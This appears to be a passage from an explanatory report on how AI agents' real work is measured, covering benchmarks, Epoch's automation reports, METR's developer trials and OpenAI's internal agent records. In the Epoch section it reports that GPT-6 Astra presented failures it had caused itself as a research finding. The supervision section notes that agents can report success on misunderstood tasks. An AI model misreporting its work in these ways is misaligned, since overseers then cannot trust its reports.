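| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every agent automated a smaller share of the total value than of the projects, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more. With so few successes, one expensive project could change the ranking. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have automated 0.4% of the projects but 16% of the total value, about 13 times the value Manus automated.

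Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of a set of projects if clients use the cheapest acceptable method for each. In the five-project example, suppose the agent completes each small project for $5. The set then costs $20 + $1,800 = $1,820 instead of $2,000, a fall of 9%. This calculation leaves out the cost of failures. If the agent also spent $80 on the large project before a person had to do it, the fall would be only 5%.

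Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, instead describes cost savings as the average percentage saved per project. In the same example, the agent saves 90% on four projects and nothing on the fifth, so the average is 72%. Clients as a group would still have saved only $180 out of $2,000, or 9%.

Scoring by count or by value doesn't correct for the mix of work in the benchmark. Mazeika and colleagues note that jobs on Upwork are more skewed towards software than its list of categories suggests, and agents tend to do best at software. Suppose an agent can do 10% of design projects and 60% of software projects. It would score 20% on a benchmark with four design projects for every software project, but it could do 35% of the jobs in a market split evenly between the two.

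### Epoch AI's own work

Freelance briefs have to make sense to a stranger, while employees often rely on what they know about their employer. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested agents on work its own staff do. Its researcher Anson Ho began in February 2026 with *How close is AI to taking my job*, which tried the best agents of the time on some of Ho's regular tasks and found that the agents failed all of them.

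Epoch expanded the idea into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October report, six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model got one attempt at each task, without human help.

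Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the points on which it would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

An agent can score 65% on a task and still be far from passing it. If a task had ten points and an agent had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. To pass half of these tasks, it would need a 93% chance on each point. In practice, the points aren't independent, and some are harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments.

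In one pilot experiment, Astra capped the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent could meet most of a rubric and still reach a wrong main conclusion because of an error like this.

Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the task had stayed in with a full score, the average would have been about 68% and one of the 12 tasks would have passed instead of none. Removing tasks once agents can do them makes sense if Epoch wants to know what agents still can't do, but the scores will then understate progress over time.

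The November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would do at, say, an accounting firm.

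### From scores to jobs

Work that fails these tests can still save labour. Suppose an Epoch task takes an employee ten hours, and an agent's result meets 65% of the rubric. If checking the result takes an hour and the missing points make up 35% of the work, the employee finishes in 4.5 hours. If the missing points are the hard ones and make up 80% of the work, the job takes nine hours, including the check. If the agent has made an error like Astra's, the employee may have to run the whole experiment again.

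RLI's rejected projects also vary in how much of the work a professional could reuse. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier models', but the prongs that hold the stone looked carelessly made. A jeweller might be able to keep most of the model and redo the prongs. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom would save an architect almost no work, because the 3D model behind it was unusable.

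RLI, however, covers only part of a freelancer's job. Its briefs are complete because the researchers checked them and asked the freelancers for anything missing. In real projects, the freelancer also has to find the client, agree on a price and work out what the client wants. Suppose a freelancer spends 26 hours a week on projects and 14 on everything else. If an agent took over 15.8% of the projects and they were of average length, it would save about four hours, or 10% of the week. An agent with a perfect score would still leave the freelancer with 14 hours of other work. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such benchmarks to shift people's time toward planning, delegating and checking rather than eliminate their jobs.

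Allowing only one attempt can also understate what agents can do. Freelancers often show a client a draft and revise it, so the professional's version may include changes the client asked for. An agent whose animation has the wrong colours fails, even if it could have fixed them in a minute after one comment.

Clients also pay for someone to answer for mistakes. If a floor plan has a wall in the wrong place, the client can ask the freelancer to correct it and leave a bad rating if the freelancer refuses. A client might pay $200 for a plan on those terms but only $160 for the same file from someone they could never contact again. If an agent produced that file, RLI would credit the agent with the full $200.

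## METR's developer experiments: timing the people who supervise agents

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index evaluate finished work, so they can't show how using AI changes the time people spend on their own work. METR tested this by timing experienced programmers on their own projects, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although the programmers believed it had made them faster. That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's later experiments suggest that newer tools save time, but how much has become hard to measure.

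### The 2025 trial

The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In total, the 16 developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

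Earlier studies often counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without getting more done, because it may write longer code or encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces. To avoid this, Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before the random draw. Another developer usually reviewed each change, and the recorded time included making any corrections the reviewer asked for, so submitting careless AI code would not have saved much time.

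The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. But they also happened to be slightly harder: the developers had predicted that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. The researchers corrected for this with a regression:

ln T = α + β × A + δ × ln F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. ε is the variation that F and A don't explain. The estimated effect of AI on task time is e^β − 1, an increase of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Because the equation uses logarithms, a 20% delay on a half-hour task counts as much as one on a four-hour task.

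The interval starts at 2%, so it only just excludes no effect, and resampling the developers as well as the tasks widened it somewhat. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeated trials might find if AI's effect varied between them as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results could range from 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. METR's trial is therefore good evidence that early-2025 AI didn't greatly speed up these 16 developers, but much weaker evidence about other programmers.

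The developers' experience probably explains part of the slowdown, since they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of the code, thought AI had saved three hours on the job. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

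METR's estimate of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon may be consistent with a slowdown on tasks of about that length, because the horizon is based on the times of people new to the code. An agent may save them a day's work without saving an experienced maintainer any time.

### Labelled screen recordings

The developers recorded their screens, and METR used some of the recordings for something close to a factory time study. People who could program watched 143 hours of video, 29% of all the time the developers spent, and noted when each activity started and ended. Their labels were accurate to about ten seconds, which is precise enough for a two-hour programming task, though too coarse for a short factory operation like drilling a pin hole.

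The researchers grouped the 27 labels into eight categories: writing code, testing and debugging, reading and searching, managing code versions and the working environment, prompting an AI, waiting for its output, reviewing that output, and being idle or doing something else. When a developer switched between reading and writing, the labeller counted the whole stretch as writing if writing took up more than half of it. Tidying AI-written code had its own label. METR checked about one submission in ten and paid a $250 bonus for accurate timings.

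The researchers then removed recordings that showed cheating, had long gaps, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 recordings, including 44 of tasks where the developer could use AI. In those 44, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly five and eleven minutes of a two-hour task. They also spent time prompting, but the paper shows that share only in a chart. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did on tasks without AI, and a somewhat larger share idle.

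If these shares hold for the whole trial, developers spend about 15 minutes waiting and reviewing on a task that takes 119 minutes with AI and 100 without. That accounts for most of the 19 extra minutes. Prompting, idling and other activities must have added about as much time as the AI saved on writing and searching, or slightly more.

Thirteen percent is a low estimate of the time that waiting, checking and repair take. If a developer rejects the AI's version of a function and writes a new one, the labeller records the rewrite as writing code. Running tests on AI code counts as testing, and a developer who pauses to decide whether to trust a design looks idle. The recordings also leave out faults that appear months later and the time a colleague spends reviewing the change. Many developers didn't record the small corrections they made after a review. METR labelled the shorter recordings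 first, so the sample has too few long tasks, which may need the most checking.

### Felt and measured time

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts' predictions were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning researchers an average of 38%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had taken 80 minutes with it but had actually taken 119, about 1.5 times as long.

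The developers were much better at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). Their logged times also matched the recordings, with a slowdown on the same tasks of 24% by the logs and 25% by the video. A developer can time a task with a clock, but to know how much time AI saved, they also need to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody can observe.

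Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People may assume that work took less time because it felt easier, and they may also forget the time they spent waiting for a model, as the stockroom managers in Senegal forgot the time they spent waiting for clients.

In 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR cautions that there are reasons to doubt such large gains. If these workers overestimated as much as the developers in the trial, the true figure would be between 0.94 and 1.3. That correction is rough, because the trial measured speed and these estimates are of value. METR (2026) asked about the two separately, defining speed by how long tasks take and value by what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Suppose someone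 uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. Their speed has increased tenfold, but if the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of their usual work, the gain in value is twofold.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

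| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR still thinks AI was probably saving these developers time, and more than the table shows, because the trial was missing the people and tasks likely to gain most. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

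Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, so AI saves half the time. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Even with all ten included, METR's regression would estimate only 24%, because it averages the percentage changes instead of adding up the hours.

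The bias continued after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they gave up on the tasks that took longest, the average time without AI would look too short.

Agents also make it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and works on something else during the 30 minutes it runs. The task took 40 minutes by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's time. If the task would take 35 minutes by hand, the agent made it 14% slower by the first measure and saved 71% of the time by the second. Developers in the trial told METR (2026) that they found it hard to report how long such tasks took.

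TFD (2026), a blogger, reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers presumably withheld tasks where they expected even larger gains. The reanalysis doesn't show how large the gains on those withheld tasks would have been.

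METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial no longer reliably measures by how much. METR has also tried using 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions, but only to put an upper limit on the gain.

### One task and two models

In a pilot published in November 2026, METR avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants all had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave each person eight hours of active working time. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

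The comparison covers only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as they are without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 would make them about 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI.

A speedup of this kind also depends on how quickly progress slows. Suppose people with the weaker model cut the script's running time by 40% in the first 4.4 hours and by a total of 42% after eight. People who reach 42% in 4.4 hours with the stronger model have worked 1.8 times as fast, but their script is only slightly better than what the other group had at 4.4 hours. Anyone can also check the result of METR's task by timing the script, whereas most software changes need somebody to decide whether the code is good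 enough to keep.

### Code that passes the tests

METR looked at that decision after the first trial, partly to explain the slowdown. It had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. The agent's code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. When METR (2025) reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, none was ready to merge into the project's official code.

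Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not fully do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of these four, and at least 15 minutes for any of them. That average is about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken on average to do the tasks themselves.

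The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 changes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed the tests. Even a failed draft might therefore save nearly 40% of the work, a figure that GDPval lacks. But METR's reviewers estimated the repair times instead of making the repairs, and they could compare each change with the human developer's finished version, which someone using an agent at work would not have. Instructing the agent and finding its mistakes also take time. If they take more than 36 minutes, starting with the agent takes longer than doing the average task by hand.

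For a larger study in March 2026, METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 changes written by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bugs in public software, and about nine in ten of the changes had passed its automated tests. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each change. METR (2026) estimates that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for maintainers' occasional inconsistency.

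To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with an acceptance rate of 34% scored 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the automatic tests, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 29 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

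The maintainers rejected changes because they had poor style, broke other code, or didn't fix the fault. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mainly from better code quality. Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested, so the rejection rate for late-2026 models could be much lower.

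### How many agents one person can supervise

If each agent needs attention only now and then, one person can run several. More than 20 years ago, robotics researchers worked out how many robots a person can run. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014), a study of drones, defines neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, called the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out.

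With N for neglect time and I for interaction time, each robot goes through a cycle of N + I minutes and takes up I minutes of the person's attention in each cycle. The number of robots that fit into one person's time is therefore:

fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

If a coding agent works for 25 minutes between checks and each check takes five minutes, the fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6. The person checks one agent while the other five work, then moves straight to the next. If each check takes 15 minutes, the fan-out falls to 25/15 + 1, or about 2.7, so the person can supervise two agents without keeping either waiting, but not three.

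A person who comes back to an agent after half an hour also has to remember what it was doing. If that takes three minutes, each check takes eight minutes instead of five, and the fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.

The formula assumes that the agents need attention at regular intervals. Real agents finish early or get stuck, and two may need help at once. Suppose the working and checking times vary randomly around averages of 25 and five minutes, following the exponential distribution that engineers often use for waiting times. A person with six agents would then complete about 9.7 checks an hour instead of 12. On average, just over one agent would be waiting to be checked, yet the person would be idle about a fifth of the time.

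Neglect time is also harder to judge for a coding agent than for a robot. A robot that has driven into a wall visibly stops making progress, but a coding agent that has misunderstood the task can keep working for hours and then report success, as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's pilot experiment. Neglect time in the formula should therefore be how long someone can safely ignore the agent, not how long it can run.

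A high fan-out doesn't guarantee high output, either. At five minutes a check, a person can complete at most 12 checks an hour, however many agents are running. If the agents worked for 55 minutes between checks instead of 25, the fan-out would double to 12, but output would rise only if the agents got more done between checks, because the person would still complete 12 an hour. How much a supervisor can produce depends on how many human-equivalent hours of acceptable work each minute of supervision yields.

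### Better models and longer tasks

Suppose instructing an agent takes ten minutes and checking its result takes 10% of the time a person would have needed for the task.

| Human completion time | Supervision time | Human time per hour of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 min | 3.8 hours |
| 8 hours | 58 min | 8.3 hours |
| 40 hours | 4 h 10 min | 9.6 hours |

Longer tasks need more supervision, but it takes up a smaller share of the task's length because the instructions take the same ten minutes each time. The gain cannot exceed tenfold unless people learn to check faster or models need less checking. If a better model halved the checking time, the 40-hour task would need 2 hours 10 minutes of supervision, slightly more than two eight-hour tasks need now. A person who responds to better models by handing over longer tasks may therefore spend as many hours supervising as before,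 while getting more done.

METR's pilot suggests that better models reduce the human time needed for a fixed task, but evidence from companies is less encouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing changes, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Much of the extra work probably falls on colleagues, whose time would be missed by a trial that times only the author of each change. Because the data are observational, other changes at the companies could be part of the cause.

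*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who believed AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. Like the developers' estimates, the seven hours are self-reported.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT. Scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. Those counts exclude any checking scientists did outside the chat. OpenAI has also counted interventions in its own staff's work with agents, but a count doesn't show how long each one took.

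How fast checking time grows probably depends on the kind of task. Timing a training script that an agent has sped up takes the same few minutes whether the agent worked on it for eight hours or eighty. But a reviewer who has to read every line of a change needs about ten times as long for 5,000 lines as for 500, and perhaps longer if the parts affect one another.

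## OpenAI's internal records: agent-workdays, spending and interventions

An AI company can examine every session its own staff run with agents, on real work and over months, whereas a trial like METR's follows a few dozen people for a few hours each. In 2026, OpenAI published two accounts of its staff's agent use: *Research acceleration* on September 6 and a sequel with the same title on November 18. Both use "researcher" to mean anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. They cover most but not all of the staff's use of coding agents.

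### Agent-workdays

Before June, the total runtime of agents at OpenAI's research organization was below the researchers' total working time. In mid-August, the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent runtime each) for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or 45.6 hours. That was an elevenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about half an agent-workday.

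These numbers sound larger than they are because an agent-workday is only eight hours, so a single agent running day and night adds up to three agent-workdays every day. The August figure is therefore equivalent to roughly one agent per researcher running around the clock, and the October figure to slightly less than two.

Over two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest moment of their average day. This count includes subagents, which an agent starts by itself to handle parts of a job, so one request can produce a peak of four. The measure also treats someone who runs four agents for ten minutes a day the same as someone who keeps four busy all afternoon.

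To turn runtime into work done, one needs two more numbers:

human-equivalent hours = agent runtime × speed × useful share

Speed is how many hours of human work the agent does in an hour, and the useful share is the fraction of that work that ends up in results people accept. The table applies a few invented values to OpenAI's runtime.

| Speed relative to a person | Useful share | August (24.8 agent-hours) | October (45.6 agent-hours) |
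|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 40% | 40 human hours | 73 human hours |
| 4 times | 20% | 20 human hours | 36 human hours |
| Same | 40% | 10 human hours | 18 human hours |
| Same | 20% | 5 human hours | 9 human hours |

The same 3.1 agent-workdays could thus be worth a full working week or less than one working day. In the last case, a researcher who spends more than five hours a day instructing agents and checking their work would get more done without them. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

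Runtime can even fall as agents become more efficient. If OpenAI switched to a model that did the same work twice as fast, the August figure would fall from 3.1 to 1.55. An agent that waits all night for a training run to finish may also raise the figure while doing almost nothing.

Counts of tokens have the same weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found from usage records that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. This increase does not show that research sped up fiftyfold. Experiments are a more direct measure of research, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. But OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which lets researchers run more experiments with or without agents.

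The drop in researchers' requests for help is more modest evidence, but it may be more informative about human time. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding them, and researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Agents seem to have taken over some of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do, although the hours saved would be hard to estimate from a count of posts.

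### What the agents cost

OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges outside customers. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By October these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median had risen 62% in a month, and the 90th percentile had risen 105%.

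How spending on agents compares with spending on labour depends on the assumed cost of a researcher. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost half as much as a person in August and twice as much in October. OpenAI's researchers earn far more than that. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year and works 240 days, each day costs about $4,170. At that rate, the median researcher's agents would have cost 58% as much as a researcher in October, and agents at the 90th percentile of researchers would have cost five and a half times as much as a researcher.

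OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so it spends less cash than this. But the chips that run the agents can't train new models at the same time, so the list price may overstate or understate the cost to OpenAI, depending on what else the company would do with the chips.

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the spending data for Epoch AI. Median spending rose fourfold from mid-August to October, which is consistent with doubling every month, but average runtime grew only 1.8-fold over the same period. Dividing median spending by average runtime gives about $24 per agent-hour in August and $53 in October, though combining a median with an average makes the comparison imperfect. Much of the growth in spending may therefore reflect a higher cost per hour rather than more hours. OpenAI warned that total spending can rise because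 researchers switch to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them change.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep access to the best agents for three months. If a team of ten would do as well with six people and agents, agents make each person 10/6, or about 1.7, times as productive. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR for the value of their work.

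It is also the same kind of evidence, which is not strong, because nobody on these teams actually lost four colleagues. When Anthropic used a survey of its own staff to argue that the risk from automated research was low, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at giving calibrated answers to such questions.

### How researchers divide their time

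In its November account, OpenAI classified researchers' contributions by research area and added them up in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any area. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It called the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of time worked.

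That caution is right by the standards of work sampling, in which random observations would include time people spent waiting or staring at a graph. A tally of contributions includes only work that leaves a record, so a researcher who spends four days working out why an idea failed and one day writing code may appear in the data mainly as someone who wrote code. Researchers' waiting would be at least as easy to miss in this data as the stockroom managers' waiting was in Senegal.

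A work-sampling study also measures each category as a share of all work, and in a growing organization every category can grow at once even though the shares can't all rise. If safety work went from 100 workweeks out of 1,000 to 177 out of 1,500, it grew 77%, but its share rose only from 10% to 11.8%. Because the categories are subjects rather than activities, they can show that more people work on safety, but not how much of anyone's day goes into supervising agents, which would help interpret the runtime.

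In September, OpenAI classified its agents' activities by sorting their tokens into a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction. Sampling error is probably negligible because OpenAI could classify tokens in bulk, but classification errors don't shrink with volume. Tokens are also a strange measure of effort, because a decision to abandon a project can take a team a month and fit in one sentence, while an agent monitoring a training run can produce pages of text a day.

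An ordinary sampling study would take less effort. OpenAI could message researchers at random moments and ask what they were doing. If 20% of 1,000 answers were "checking an agent's work", the margin of error for that share would be about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because several answers would come from the same person.

### Success without help

OpenAI's most informative figures measure whether agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents completed 46% without human intervention among tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

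| Estimated human time | Completed without intervention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The hours in these bands are the time a person would need for the task, not the agent's runtime. Fortune (2026) confused the two when it described an earlier version of the data as covering tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours".

OpenAI had announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The table doesn't contradict this, because the announcement described work done with human direction. But agents working alone failed to finish about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day.

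A model used each session's records to estimate how long the task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Nobody timed people on these tasks. If the model tends to double the true length, the 46% actually applies to tasks of one to two hours. The estimate could also depend on how the session went, since a task that an agent spent hours on may look longer than one it solved immediately.

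In the September charts, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the success rate considerably. For example, if 60 of 100 sessions had a clear outcome and 28 of those succeeded, the published rate would be 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. OpenAI also dropped any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This removes the noisiest results, but a point based on 50 sessions would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

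Success varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. The overall success rate can therefore rise when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring made up 20% of a researcher's requests and serving code the rest, the overall rate would be 36%. At 60% monitoring, it would be 57%.

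OpenAI itself cautioned that researchers choose what to delegate and may have become better at choosing. The bias can also run the other way. Someone who finds that agents handle routine four-hour jobs well may start giving them awkward ones, and the success rate would then understate the improvement. OpenAI reported that researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks over the year, so both effects are probably present. A company could separate them by giving each new model the same past requests, at least where the files and systems still exist.

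### What an intervention costs

According to the September account, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. So tasks that agents didn't finish alone often still succeeded. For example, if 20 out of 100 four-to-eight-hour tasks succeeded without help, more than 40 must have succeeded in total, because unaided successes were fewer than half of all successes.

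How much that matters depends on how long the interventions took, including the time spent working out what was wrong. Someone may spend an afternoon finding out that the agent should have used the other dataset, then ten seconds typing the instruction.

In a hypothetical set of 100 six-hour tasks, researchers would need 600 hours to do everything by hand. Agents finish 35 tasks alone, as in October, and another 35 after one intervention each, and the researchers redo the remaining 30 by hand. Checking takes 20 minutes a task. The researchers work about 231 hours in all if each intervention takes half an hour, and 318 if each takes three hours. If they never intervened and redid all 65 unfinished tasks themselves, they would work 423 hours. The unassisted success rate is 35% in all three cases, so readers can't tell from it alone whether agents save the researchers about 30% of their time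 or about 60%.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these records to dispute the best-known charts of AI progress. Google had published similar internal data with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compared the internal 80% time horizons with those that benchmark scores predict. He extrapolated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September 1. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

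OpenAI's published success rates broadly support the 12-minute figure. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the midpoints of the two October bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. Two points are very few for a curve, and both 80% figures lie far below the shortest band used. By this rough fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, while the 80% horizon barely changed. That fits another of Naam's claims, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

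Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure, which favors tidy problems over the messy ones common in real work. METR largely agrees and has been adding messier tasks. The dispute is over how much of a 133-fold gap this explains.

Some of it comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched each company's models with their own benchmark scores, the ratios dropped to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The fourfold difference is presumably because the 26.7-hour figure is for the best model from any company. Critics had suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead, which is hard to check because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

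Another weakness is that Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into METR's hours instead of using horizons METR had measured. Horizons grow exponentially with the index, so a modest error in a score or in the conversion becomes a large error in hours. METR's own results point to a lower figure. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a work week. If that is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be around four hours, assuming it is about a tenth as long, as Claude Opus 4.6's was. Four hours is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with the 133 times that Naam's method gives.

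Another difference is that METR times newcomers to a project. OpenAI's bands are supposed to reflect how long the work would take a person in general, but a model that reads a researcher's session may well estimate how long it would take a colleague. If a newcomer needs five times as long as a colleague, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be an hour on METR's scale, and the 20-fold gap would shrink to fourfold.

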